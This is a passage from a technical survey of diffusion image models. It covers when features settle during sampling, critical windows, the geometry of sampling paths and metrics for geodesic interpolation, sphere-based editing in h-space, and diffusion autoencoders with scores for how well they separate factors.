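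They described sampling as random motion in a landscape whose slope pushes the sample downhill. At first the landscape has one valley, at 0, and the slope undoes any chance movement to either side. The valley floor becomes a ridge when the image's weight √α_t reaches 0.6436 (σ of about 1.19). Chance movements around this time determine which image results.

The density splits slightly later, at σ = 1. Causin and Marta (2026) explain the gap in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*. The sampler's motion includes a rescaling as well as the score, so samples start to move away from the centre while the density still has one peak. When they do so depends on the sampler and the noise schedule. For this dataset and the usual schedule, their formula gives no finite threshold for deterministic sampling, so the motion is always away from 0 and the sign of x_T determines the image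 from the start. Edits at T, such as those of Park and colleagues, rely on this property of deterministic sampling.

To look for a similar transition in trained models, Raya and Ambrogioni started sampling from pure noise at later and later steps. On five image datasets, image quality stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting step and then fell sharply. Starting late from Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of the noisy data also improved fast sampling. With ten steps on 64 × 64 CelebA faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance improved from 36.66 to 23.79 for the original sampler and from 19.37 to 15.82 for DDIM. These results suggest that the early noisy samples contain little structure beyond a mean and a covariance, but they don't show when particular features are determined.

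A second test examined the landscape along curves between pairs of generated faces. The landscape changed from one valley to two, but considerably later than the drop in quality. Raya and Ambrogioni conclude that real data involve several transitions, and that individual images separate after the broad transitions.

### Predicting the time of the split

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, give a formula for when sampling commits to one of two classes, an event they call speciation. Let Λ be the variance of the data along their first principal component, which they assume separates the classes. Speciation happens at about the step where

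α_t · Λ = 1

At that point, the remaining signal along this direction has about the same variance as the noise.

In their data, the timing of speciation also depends on image size. For 16 × 16 ImageNet pictures of pandas and seashores, Λ is 3.05, which puts speciation at about step 330 on the usual 1,000-step schedule. For 32 × 32 pictures, Λ is 12.11 and speciation comes at about step 495. Four times as many pixels give about four times the variance, so the class is determined earlier in sampling, as in the example of the sky and the earring.

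To test the prediction, Biroli and colleagues made two copies of a noisy sample partway through sampling, continued each with its own random noise, and used a classifier to check whether they ended in the same class. The classes matched in about half of cases, as expected by chance, when the researchers split the copies well before the predicted time, and nearly always when they split them well after it. The curves for five image datasets were similar once the researchers divided time by the predicted speciation time.

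They also describe a later transition, called collapse, in which the trajectory falls towards a single training image. It occurs if the network learns the exact score of its training set, unless that set is exponentially large in the number of dimensions. They had to train on as few as 200 images to observe it. Collapse would eliminate the semantic directions, because only one image would remain compatible with x_t and the covariance would be practically zero. Any useful directions at low noise therefore depend on the network learning a smoother function than the exact score of its training images.

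Later work extends these results to other kinds of data. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same three phases (before speciation, between speciation and collapse, and after collapse) in models of discrete variables. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses models that jointly generate two linked kinds of data. Because of the link, speciation happens at different times for what the two have in common and for how they differ.

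### Uneven data

Real classes are rarely mirror images of each other. Causin and Marta prove that without exact symmetry, the existing peak normally continues and a new one appears some distance away, rather than the peak splitting in two. They confirmed this on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. A peak split evenly only when they made the data symmetric artificially.

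At the moment a new peak appears, the Jacobian of the score has a singular value of zero, normally in just one direction. This direction would rank first among the tangent directions as Saito and Matsubara define them. Small errors in the score affect the timing of the transition almost entirely through their component along this direction. Some small networks failed to separate the classes at all, although their overall error was low. A low average denoising error is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a particular distinction.

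### Critical windows

A critical window is a short part of sampling in which a feature of the final image settles. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) studies these windows by adding noise to a finished image for a time t, denoising it, and checking which features survive. The paper proves bounds on the windows for data made up of separate clusters.

One of their examples has four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a variance of 1. Suppose the original point comes from the cluster at −14,900. After a little noise, denoising returns a point in the same cluster. After more noise, it may return a point in either of the two clusters on the left, and after still more, in any of the four. The main terms in the bounds are logarithms of distances, and in this example the period in which the side can be recovered but the cluster cannot runs from about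 5.3 (ln 200) to 10.3 (ln 29,800). Generation runs in the opposite direction, so sampling settles the side first and then the cluster.

They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 250 pictures of cars, with 500 sampling steps and CLIP to label the features. The share of images that kept their original background fell by 25% when the noise increased from step 480 to step 490. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490, while agreement on colour declined more gradually between steps 450 and 470. Generation runs through these steps in reverse, so the background and size settle before the colour, all within roughly the first tenth of sampling. This may be one reason Park and colleagues found it hard to change a whole Stable Diffusion image at 0.7T.

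In 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, generated with 100 steps, agreement on gender fell from over 80% to about 50% between steps 80 and 84. The theory fits gender well because CLIP had only two labels to choose from. Li and Chen acknowledge that it does not cover features that vary continuously. For example, it should take less noise to turn an orange car red or yellow than to turn it purple. Age and head pose, which many of the editing methods target, are also continuous, so they may not have a sharp window.

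In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for critical windows in two diffusion transformers. They measured how much the score changes when the model receives a class or prompt, and how much it changes when each image patch can attend only to nearby patches. The two effects were large at about the same times. This makes sense if deciding what an object is requires information from the whole image, while filling in its texture does not.

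They also repeated the test of adding noise and denoising. In DiT-XL, a model of ImageNet classes, the class began to change when the noise reached about t = 0.5, on a scale from 0 for clean to 1 for pure noise. In Stable Diffusion 3, the threshold was close to 1. They predict that stronger models will have critical windows at higher noise levels. But the thresholds could also differ because the Stable Diffusion images were larger, at 512 × 512 pixels instead of 256 × 256, or because the same t does not mean the same amount of noise in the two models.

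In DiT-XL, the class label changed the score most at around t = 0.2, after the class had already settled. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency, but the label may still help with details typical of the class, since a large change in the score doesn't necessarily change the class of the result.

### The shape of the path

Although the local directions change, the paths from noise to image have a very regular shape. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied deterministic trajectories in models of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On ImageNet, the path was about 8,800 units long but on average stayed within about 30 units of the straight line between its ends. That line and two further directions were enough to reconstruct each path with almost no visible difference. An earlier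 version of the work, *On the Trajectory Regularity of ODE-based Diffusion Sampling* (2024), describes the shape as straight, then curved, then straight again.

If x is the noisy sample divided by √α_t, as before, deterministic sampling follows

dx/dσ = (x − P)/σ

where P is the predicted clean image. While P stays the same, x moves straight towards it. At high noise P is close to the average of the whole dataset and hardly changes, so the path is nearly straight. It bends when P starts to change, which is also when the features of the image are settling.

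Most of the path's length comes from removing noise, which makes its straightness less remarkable. The curvature of the ImageNet paths began to rise about 7,000 units along, when σ had fallen from 80 to roughly 17. A 64 × 64 colour image with typical pixel values of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, is a vector of length about 55. A deviation of 30 is tiny compared with the path but more than half the length of such an image.

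Each path has its own three-dimensional subspace, and the researchers rotated the paths to line them up, so the common shape also doesn't provide a common set of semantic directions. Since the shape was nearly the same whatever the image contained, the content must lie mainly in the path's orientation and endpoint. The common shape is more useful for choosing time steps. Chen and colleagues used it to improve image quality when sampling with only five to ten runs of the denoiser.

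### Averaging a concept step by step

If the directions change throughout sampling, a typical example of a concept cannot come from averaging activations at a single step. Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn (2026), in *Diffusion Mental Averages*, average a whole set of trajectories instead. For a prompt such as "astronaut", they start from 1,000 random noises and repeat three operations at each of the first ten of 20 sampling steps:

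1. Compute the average bottleneck activations of the 1,000 noisy samples.
2. Adjust each noisy sample, over 300 rounds of optimisation, until its own activations are close to the average.
3. Denoise all the samples by one step.

Ordinary sampling then completes the image. The procedure took about ten hours on one graphics card. Inserting the average activations directly would be much faster but would leave the skip features unchanged, whereas adjusting the noisy samples changes both the activations and the skip features.

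They tested 12 concepts and compared the results with a plain average of the compressed image codes and with two methods adapted from dataset distillation, D4M and MGD³. Consistency is the average difference between results from different starting noises. Representativeness is the average distance from the results to the 1,000 ordinary samples. The table below uses CLIP for both measures. ImageReward predicts human preference.

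| Method | Consistency (lower is better) | Representativeness (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of image codes | 0 | 0.473 | −2.262 |
| D4M | 0.168 | 0.197 | 0.823 |
| MGD³ | 0.180 | 0.195 | 0.755 |
| Diffusion Mental Averages | 0.031 | 0.179 | 1.002 |

Averaging the codes gives a result that is perfectly consistent by construction, but blurry. The new method gives sharp images that are nearly the same whatever the starting noise. Aligning only the first half of the steps was enough, which fits the evidence that most of an image's content is determined early.

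From the second step on, the samples being averaged have already moved towards each other, so the result is not an ordinary average. Its fine details are therefore typical of images that share the average layout, and might not be typical of the concept as a whole.

Concepts with several distinct forms show this most clearly. The single average for "fan" showed only an electric fan, not the other meaning. In the two-image example, an average trajectory would stay near 0 until the peaks separated and then have to end at one of them. Causin and Marta's analysis suggests that, with uneven data, the trajectory could follow the older peak, which would favour the more common form.

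For such concepts, Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues group the samples by their CLIP vectors and average within each group. They use CLIP vectors because the bottleneck activations vary too much between timesteps to give reliable groups. Averaging often produced pictures that did not match the group, so they also fine-tuned the model lightly on each group. The mismatch suggests that images close together in CLIP's space can be far apart in the bottleneck.

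*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) defines a prototype as a peak in the density of noisy samples. At low noise the peak is close to an individual example, and at high noise it represents a broad class. A concept therefore has a prototype at every noise level, whereas Diffusion Mental Averages combines the noise levels into one picture.

The averages can also show what a model generates by default. "Italy" gave a Venetian canal in all four versions of Stable Diffusion tested. "Soldier" gave a man in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a female cadet in a version fine-tuned on anime. These pictures partly reflect the sampling settings. The researchers used strong guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on each noise prediction and reduces variety. The method also worked on DiT-XL, which has no bottleneck. The output of its last transformer block gave the most consistent averages.

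## Distances and shortest paths between noisy images

The pullback metric of Park and colleagues gives the length of a small step from a noisy image. Adding up the lengths of many small steps gives the length of a path, which makes it possible to look for the shortest path between two images. Researchers have proposed several metrics for this purpose, and a step that is long under one may be short under another.

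### Length, energy and geodesics

Let γ(s) be a path through the space of noisy images, with s running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and let v be its velocity at s. A metric supplies a matrix G at every point, and the path then has

length = ∫ √(vᵀG v) ds

energy = ½ ∫ vᵀG v ds

A geodesic is a path of minimum length between its endpoints. A path's length does not depend on the speed of travel along it, but its energy does. A path of length 3 has an energy of 4.5 at constant speed, but 5 if it covers 2 units in the first half of the time and 1 in the second. Minimising the energy therefore gives the shortest path and spaces its points evenly. In practice, researchers place a row of points between two fixed ends and move them by gradient descent until the energy stops falling.

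A good metric should give geodesics that stay among plausible images. Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel, by contrast, produces a double exposure. *Riemannian Metric Matching for Scalable Geometric Modeling of Distributions* (2026) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits. Straight blends of two digits contain faint strokes from both, whereas the shortest paths under a learned metric deform one digit smoothly into the other.

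Blending noisy samples and then denoising them works better than blending pixels, but a straight-line average shortens the noise vectors and gives blurry images. Spherical interpolation (slerp) preserves their length but ignores the images' content. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models*, found that slerp sometimes doubled objects such as houses and trees.

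### Why the usual metric gives a cross-fade

For GANs and variational autoencoders, the usual approach is to pull ordinary distance between images back to the latent space. This works because the latent vector has far fewer numbers than the image. Suppose the data are the points of a circle of radius 1, and we want the shortest path between the opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The straight chord has length 2 and the half circle has length 3.14, but the chord's midpoint, (0, 0), is 1 unit away from every data point. A decoder whose only latent variable is the angle can't produce that midpoint, so its shortest path is the half circle.

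In a diffusion model, x_T has as many numbers as the image, and Karczewski and colleagues prove that this makes the approach fail. Their argument for the deterministic sampler has three steps:

1. The pullback length of a path in x_T equals the ordinary length of the path of decoded images.
2. No path between two images is shorter than the straight line between them.
3. The sampler is invertible, so each point on that line has exactly one starting noise. These starting noises form a path whose length equals the minimum from step 2, which makes it the geodesic.

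The geodesic decodes to the chord in the circle example and to a cross-fade between two photographs. The same holds for paths between noisy samples x_t if the remaining sampling steps serve as the decoder. The proof assumes only that sampling with the denoiser is invertible, so models trained on completely different data would give the same cross-fade.

Step 3 fails in the ideal case where the data lie exactly on the circle and a perfect sampler removes all the noise, because almost every starting noise then ends on the circle rather than inside it. If sampling stops at a small positive noise level, it remains invertible, and the starting noises that decode to the inside of the circle occupy a tiny region. Random sampling would almost never hit this region, but a geodesic can still pass through it.

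### Does the proof cover the bottleneck metric?

Park and colleagues pull distance back from the bottleneck activations rather than the finished image, and the map from noisy images to activations need not be invertible. A path's length is still the length of the path its activations trace, which can't be less than the straight-line distance between the activations at its two ends. Whether any path is that short depends on the sizes of the input and the bottleneck.

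In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the noisy code has 16,384 numbers and the bottleneck has 81,920. The activations that noisy codes can produce therefore form a surface within the larger bottleneck space, and a straight line between two points on the surface will usually leave it. Geodesics have to bend with the surface, so the collapse proof does not apply.

In *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) work in this setting to give photographed faces an artistic style. They start from a weighted average of the noisy samples for the photograph and the style image, then adjust it to bring its activations closer to the same weighted average of the two images' activations. If no noisy sample produces that average, they look for a nearby point on the surface that comes closest. Each adjustment uses only the Jacobian's top singular vector, and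 adding more vectors barely changed the results. They treat their geometric justification as valid only for small steps, not for the whole route from photograph to style image.

In the 256 × 256 face models, by contrast, the noisy image has more numbers than the bottleneck (196,608 against 32,768). At least 163,840 independent directions in the noisy image therefore leave the activations unchanged, to a first approximation. Steps in these directions have zero length, so shortest paths are not unique. If a continuous path of noisy images produces all the activations on the straight line between the endpoints' activations, that path is a geodesic, and a version of the collapse occurs in h-space. This need not produce a cross-fade, because blending activations is different from blending pixels.

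Park and colleagues use their metric to find directions at a single noisy image rather than paths between two images, so a proof about geodesics does not undermine their edits. Their assumption that h-space is flat is more open to question. Saito and Matsubara object that this assumption limits the metric, just as assuming a flat image space limits the metrics used for GANs.

### Measuring changes in a distribution

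Karczewski and colleagues' alternative relies on random sampling, where a noisy sample x_t leads to a probability distribution over clean images, p(x_0 | x_t), instead of a single image. The Fisher–Rao metric, a standard tool from statistics, measures a step by how much this distribution changes. For a small step dx,

KL(p(x_0 | x_t) ‖ p(x_0 | x_t + dx)) ≈ ½ dxᵀG dx

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With an ideal denoiser, every point on a path represents a distribution over real data, so a double exposure has no probability at any stage.

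However, this metric also collapses when applied to x_T alone. With random sampling, x_T has almost no influence on the image, so every step has a length close to zero. Karczewski and colleagues therefore add time as a coordinate and call each pair (x_t, t) a point in spacetime. A clean image is a point at t = 0, where the distribution contains only that image. A path between two clean images can go up to higher noise levels, move between noisy images, and return to t = 0.

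Computing lengths in this space looks difficult because p(x_0 | x_t) has no simple formula. But these distributions form an exponential family, a class whose members differ only through a few parameters in an exponent. To see this, rescale the noisy sample as in the previous section, so that x = x_0 + σn. If q is the data distribution, Bayes' rule gives

p(x_0 | x) ∝ q(x_0) · exp(x·x_0/σ² − ‖x_0‖²/(2σ²))

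The noisy sample and the noise level enter only through the parameters η = (x/σ², −1/(2σ²)). These multiply the quantities x_0 and ‖x_0‖², whose averages over the distribution are μ = (E[x_0 | x], E[‖x_0‖² | x]). For a path of N points, the energy is then approximately

energy ≈ (N − 1)/2 · Σ (η_{n+1} − η_n)·(μ_{n+1} − μ_n)

The first part of μ is the predicted clean image, P. The second part is ‖P‖² plus σ² times the trace of P's Jacobian, which one can estimate with a single random vector. Computing μ at each point therefore takes one run of the denoiser and one Jacobian-vector product, without any sampling.

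In the dataset of two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, ‖x_0‖² is always 1, so only the first part matters. With σ = 1, moving x from 0 to 0.5 changes η by 0.5 and μ by 0.46, which gives a length of √(0.5 × 0.46), or about 0.48. With σ = 4, the same move has a length of about 0.03. With σ = 80, a typical starting noise level, the length is below 0.0001.

*The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) derives a related metric from Schrödinger bridges, random processes that connect two given distributions. This metric measures both the distribution of clean endpoints and how much a noisy sample reveals about where the process began. The training loss contains no information about the latter.

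### Edit distance, sampling paths and a molecule

Karczewski and colleagues define the Diffusion Edit Distance between two clean images as the length of the geodesic between them. They interpret this path as adding just enough noise to remove what is specific to the first image, then denoising to introduce what is specific to the second. In their examples, the path reached higher noise levels when the two images were less alike.

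The distance between two different clean images is effectively infinite, because each image is represented by a distribution containing only that image, and the two distributions do not overlap. The researchers therefore start and end each path at a low noise level (σ = 0.37 for images), and the distance depends partly on this choice. Finding one path took about six minutes on a graphics card.

They compared the edit distance with two common measures on 20 pairs of images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Its correlation with LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of similarity, was −7%, so it does not measure how different two pictures look. Its correlation with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, was 53%. SSIM is higher for more similar images, so a distance should correlate negatively with it. The researchers may have reversed its sign, but they do not state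 their sign convention.

They also compared geodesics with ordinary deterministic sampling paths in EDM2, a model of 512 × 512 ImageNet pictures. With the same endpoints, the two looked almost identical, although detail seemed to appear slightly earlier along the geodesic. This suggests ordinary sampling is close to the shortest route from noise to image, but the search for the geodesic may not have moved far from the sampling path, because it started there and took very small steps. Larger steps made the calculation fail. In a one-dimensional example, the geodesics were noticeably straighter than the sampling paths at high noise.

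The clearest practical result is for alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use as a test case. The task is to find routes between two of its stable shapes that avoid high-energy shapes. The researchers computed a geodesic between the two and moved simulated molecules along it, with 128 random, energy-guided steps at each of its 128 points. They generated 1,000 routes with each method and averaged the routes' highest energies. The lowest possible value is 36.42.

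| Method | Average highest energy | Energy evaluations (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spacetime geodesic | 37.36 | 32, including 16 for training data |
| Random search, fixed-length routes | 42.54 | 1,290 |
| Random search, variable-length routes | 58.11 | 21 |
| Doob's Lagrangian | 66.24 | 38 |

The geodesic method came within 1 unit of the minimum. But the problem has only two variables, both angles in the molecule, so the result is weak evidence about images. The comparison with Doob's Lagrangian, a specialised method, is also uncertain because Karczewski and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance.

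### Measuring changes in the score

Saito and Matsubara use the metric G = J_sᵀJ_s, where J_s is the Jacobian of the score. Under this metric, the length of a small step is the size of the change it causes in the score. The score changes little along the data manifold, so paths that follow the manifold are short.

At a fixed noise level, the score metric and the Fisher–Rao metric rank directions in opposite orders. The exponential-family formula gives the Fisher–Rao matrix as √α_t/(1 − α_t) times the Jacobian of the predicted clean image, and this Jacobian is large along the manifold. For example, if the data are two-pixel images whose second pixel is always zero and α_t is 0.9, a unit step along the line of data has length 3 under Fisher–Rao and 1 under the score metric. A unit step off the line, which the denoiser would undo, has length 0 under Fisher–Rao and 10 under the score metric.

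To interpolate between two photographs, Saito and Matsubara use DDIM inversion to bring both to 0.6T and connect them by slerp. They then adjust the intermediate points to minimise

energy ≈ (N/2) · Σ ‖s(x_{i+1}) − s(x_i)‖²

where s is the score, N is the number of steps in the path and the sum covers neighbouring points. Finally, they denoise every point. Working directly on clean images gave poor results, probably because the score varies erratically there. With nine intermediate images and 500 rounds of optimisation, one path requires 4,500 evaluations of the score. *Walking the Score Manifold* (2026) combines the same metric with a neural network that learns to predict such paths, then uses them to train a model of continuous change over time.

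Saito and Matsubara tested their method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with pairs of face photographs and pairs of animal photographs. They also interpolated between the first and third of three consecutive video frames and compared the result with the real middle frame. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance for the photographs and the mean squared error, in thousandths, for three video collections; lower is better for both.

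| Method | Faces | Animals | Natural scenes | People | Buildings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line blend | 95.68 | 119.58 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Slerp | 37.84 | 26.07 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| GeodesicDiffusion | 35.98 | 25.80 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Single-direction metric | 70.95 | 59.11 | 30.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| Score-Jacobian metric | 32.54 | 21.01 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The video test is more convincing because it has a correct answer. But the score-Jacobian method's advantage over slerp may come partly from something other than its metric. Both this method and GeodesicDiffusion adjust the text embedding to fit each pair of images. Both also reconstructed the endpoints more accurately than slerp, and a metric has no effect on the endpoints. Comparing these two methods is therefore a better test of the metric, and the score-Jacobian metric did better in all five columns.

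### The case against density

GeodesicDiffusion, introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2025, makes steps shorter where the density of noisy samples is higher. Saito and Matsubara argue that this is a mistake. Favoring high density seems reasonable if plausible images are the probable ones, but they point to earlier research which found that images with very high density tend to be smooth and lack detail. A path through high-density regions can therefore lose texture halfway even if both endpoints have plenty. In their examples, GeodesicDiffusion correctly interpolated a moving arm but flattened the ripples on water.

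They also compared the metrics on two-dimensional data shaped like a letter C. Over 50 pairs of points, the standard deviation of the density along the path was 0.070 for their metric, 0.083 for slerp, 0.107 for the density-based metric and 0.161 for a straight line. The result confirms that their method keeps density closest to constant, as intended, but does not show that constant density is the right goal for images.

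Saito and Matsubara object to Azeglio and Di Bernardo's single-direction metric for a different reason. The metric, G = λssᵀ + I, adds a penalty only to movement along the score s. It was inspired by the Fisher information matrix but, unlike Karczewski and colleagues' metric, it doesn't measure changes in p(x_0 | x_t). Penalising one direction is enough if the manifold has only one dimension fewer than the surrounding space. But image codes have tens of thousands of dimensions and the manifold is estimated to have hundreds, so almost all directions off the manifold go unpenalised. Saito and Matsubara had to re-implement the method because there was no official code, so its poor results are less certain than their argument against it.

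### Correcting guidance

The score metric can also correct a single sampling step. When a text-to-image model uses strong guidance to follow a prompt, the sample can leave the manifold, which produces cartoonish pictures. If Δs is the change that guidance makes to the score, Saito and Matsubara replace it with the solution Δŝ of

(I + λG) · Δŝ = Δs

This shrinks a component of Δs more when the metric assigns a greater length to steps in its direction. In the two-pixel example, with λ at 0.1, the component along the line keeps 91% of its size and the component across it keeps 9%. The researchers only approximate the solution, but sampling still takes about three times as much computation.

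The test used 30,000 images generated from photo captions at each of three guidance strengths. The correction lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 11.69 to 11.53 at a strength of 5, from 14.29 to 13.81 at 7.5 and from 17.28 to 16.04 at 12.5. The images matched their prompts as well as before. The gain is small at ordinary strengths and larger where guidance distorts images most, as the geometric explanation predicts. A fast model that learned from the corrected sampler also improved, from 17.91 to 16.98, with no extra computation when generating images.

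### A flat metric that still bends paths

In their first paper, Saito and Matsubara wrote that their metric does not pull back any predefined metric. The later version, *Be Tangential to Manifold*, correctly describes it as the ordinary distance between scores, pulled back to the noisy images. The score has as many numbers as the noisy image, so the reasoning in Karczewski and colleagues' proof applies again. Wherever different noisy images have different scores, the score changes in a straight line along the geodesic. This geometry is mathematically as flat as the one that produces cross-fades.

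The difference is that the lines are straight in the space of scores, and the corresponding paths through noisy images can be curved. The circle shows how much this matters. With an ideal denoiser and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the two routes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) have these lengths:

| What the metric measures | Straight across | Half the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the decoded image | 2 | 3.14 |
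| Change in the distribution of clean images (Fisher–Rao) | about 8 | about 31 |
| Change in the score | about 340 | about 1.6 |

The route along the circle is shorter only under the score metric. An even shorter route under this metric, with a total length of about 1.0, moves inwards to a radius of about 0.995, where the score is zero, follows the circle there without adding any length, and moves out again. The scores along this route lie on a straight line, while the points stay very close to the data.

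Under the Fisher–Rao metric, the shortest path passes through the centre of the circle, where every point on the circle is equally likely. This fits the interpretation that the path removes information and then adds it. But the intermediate stages represent uncertainty rather than gradual movement around the circle, so a small edit distance does not imply a smooth transformation.

The straight-line description of the score metric also fails between separate groups of images. In the two-image example with σ = 0.5, the density has peaks very close to −1 and +1. The score is zero at both peaks, so a straight line between the two scores has no length. But any path between the peaks crosses a region where the score rises and falls, which gives the path a length of about 8.6. For dissimilar images, the route then depends on how the denoiser behaves in gaps where it had few training examples.

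### Moving along a sphere in h-space

*GeoNaviDiff* replaces the flat h-space of Park and colleagues with a sphere. It divides the bottleneck activations at each timestep by their norm, which puts them all at distance 1 from the origin, and then moves along the sphere's surface. The researchers present this as a local model and do not claim that all of h-space is spherical.

They argue against adding a shift to h_t, as Asyrp does, because this also changes the norm, which Jeong and colleagues linked to artefacts. Even a shift at right angles to the activation vector lengthens it. When the intended turn is 20 degrees, adding the shift directly makes the vector 6% longer and turns it by 19 degrees. When the intended turn is 60 degrees, it makes the vector 45% longer and turns it by only 46 degrees. Moving along the sphere instead therefore matters mainly for large edits.

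The method learns its edits from StyleGAN, an image generator in which many individual channels control recognisable features. Training has four main steps:

1. Reconstruct a photograph with StyleGAN, then change one channel to produce an edited copy.
2. Add the same noise to the photograph, the reconstruction and the edited copy, and record the normalised bottleneck activations of all three.
3. Find the direction and angle of the shortest arc from the reconstruction to the edited copy, and carry this arrow along the sphere to the photograph.
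4. Train a network, the Navigator, to predict the resulting arrow from the channel change, the timestep and the photograph's activations.

Comparing the edited copy with StyleGAN's reconstruction keeps reconstruction errors out of the learned direction. Parallel transport of a tangent vector along a sphere has an exact formula and preserves the vector's length, whereas Park and colleagues' single projection can shorten it. To edit a new photograph, the method follows the predicted arc and restores the original norm. At every step, it takes the activations from an unedited run of the same photograph to keep errors from accumulating.

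The method lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance relative to Asyrp from 53.9 to 26.8 on faces, from 20.9 to 13.7 on animals and from 28.5 to 18.9 on cars. Its disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76, 0.73 and 0.69 on the three datasets, and no other method with a score exceeded 0.62. These gains can't all come from the sphere, since the method also adds the Navigator, the unedited reference run and Jeong and colleagues' correction of the noisy sample. In a visual comparison that added the components one at a time, moving along the sphere preserved identity better. This supports controlling the norm but doesn't establish that the activations themselves have a spherical structure.

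### Where the names of factors come from

None of these geometries is enough on its own to identify a factor such as age or pose. Rotating a flat space or a sphere leaves all distances unchanged, so distances can't be used to tell the direction for age from a mixture of age and pose. Metrics that stretch some directions more than others rank them only by the size of the change, so Park and colleagues had to name the attributes by hand.

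A geodesic between two images changes everything that differs between them. If one portrait shows a young man without glasses and the other an old woman with glasses, the path changes age, gender and glasses together. It would isolate glasses only if the portraits differed in nothing else, and then whoever chose the portraits would have defined the factor. Saito and Matsubara's better interpolations and Karczewski and colleagues' edit distance therefore describe how images relate without dividing their differences into factors.

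GeoNaviDiff offers separate, named controls, but it takes them from StyleGAN rather than from the diffusion model. An unsupervised method groups StyleGAN's channels by their visible effects, then a vision-language model or a person inspects the resulting image sequences and keeps the groups with meaningful effects.

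## Training diffusion models to separate factors

Researchers can train an encoder that gives each image a compact code, and let the denoiser use this code to restore the image, instead of searching a finished denoiser for directions. The architecture or the training loss can then encourage different factors to occupy different parts of the code.

### Diffusion autoencoders

Most of this work extends the model in *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021). An encoder turns the clean image into a semantic code of 512 numbers. The denoiser receives this code along with the noisy sample and the step number, and uses the code to rescale and shift the channels in its layers, a technique called adaptive group normalisation. Both networks train together on the usual noise-prediction loss. Information about the clean image makes the noise easier to predict, so the encoder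 learns to put the most helpful information in the code.

The semantic code is too short to describe every detail, so x_T supplies the rest. DDIM inversion produces x_T, with the denoiser receiving the semantic code at every step. When Preechakul and colleagues kept the semantic code and drew x_T at random, only small details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed, whereas changing the semantic code produced a different person.

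They also measured how well each part of the code reconstructs a face, using 30,000 CelebA-HQ images at 128 × 128 pixels. Lower is better for both measures.

| Code | Numbers in code | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x_T from an ordinary DDIM model | 49,152 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Semantic code with random x_T | 512 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| Semantic code with inverted x_T | 49,664 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |

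The 512 numbers alone gave a reconstruction almost as close to the original, perceptually, as ordinary inversion did with 96 times as many.

Linear classifiers can also predict an image's attributes from its semantic code. Their average AUROC over 40 attributes was 0.925, compared with 0.891 for the latent space of StyleGAN. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute above a random one without it.) Moving the code along the classifier's direction for smiling changed the mouth but barely altered the hair and background.

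However, individual numbers in the code don't have to correspond to attributes. The denoiser first passes the code through a linear layer. If the encoder rotated every code and this layer reversed the rotation, the predictions and the loss would stay the same. The loss can therefore be just as low when every number mixes age with pose as when one number encodes age, so finding the direction for age still requires labels.

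### Datasets and scores

Researchers mostly measure separation on rendered images whose factors they know. Shapes3D shows one object in a room, with one image for each of the 480,000 combinations of six factors: 10 floor colours, 10 wall colours, 10 object colours, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations. Cars3D has 17,568 images, covering 183 cars at 4 elevations and 24 angles. MPI3D has seven factors, including the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height and the background colour. The standard protocol, which *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) also follows, uses the labels only for scoring, not for training.

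Kim and Mnih introduced the FactorVAE score in 2018, together with FactorVAE, a variational autoencoder. Each trial starts with a factor, such as colour, and a set of images that share its value but differ in everything else. One then finds the code coordinate that varies least among these images, relative to its normal variation. After many trials, one assigns each coordinate to the factor for which it most often varied least. The score is the share of trials in which this assignment gives the right factor.

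The DCI disentanglement score, from Eastwood and Williams, uses a predictor trained for each factor to measure how important each coordinate is for predicting that factor. A coordinate's score is 1 minus the entropy of its importance shares across the factors, with the entropy scaled to a maximum of 1. The score is therefore 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average across coordinates, weighted by their importance.

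Suppose that colour and size vary independently and by the same amount, and that the code consists of

a = 0.9 · colour + 0.1 · size

b = 0.1 · colour + 0.9 · size

Coordinate a varies least among images of the same colour, and coordinate b varies least among images of the same size, so the FactorVAE score is a perfect 1. If 90% of each coordinate's importance is for predicting one factor and 10% is for predicting the other, the entropy is 0.47 and the DCI score is 0.53. DCI can therefore detect mixing that the FactorVAE score misses.

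Scores can also disagree about which model is best. *From Core to Detail* (2026) describes a model that spread each Shapes3D colour factor evenly over two coordinates. DCI ranked it first, at 0.52 against 0.42 for a strong variational autoencoder. A third measure, the mutual information gap, compares the two most informative coordinates for each factor. It penalises this even spreading as entanglement, and it ranked the model below three variational autoencoders.

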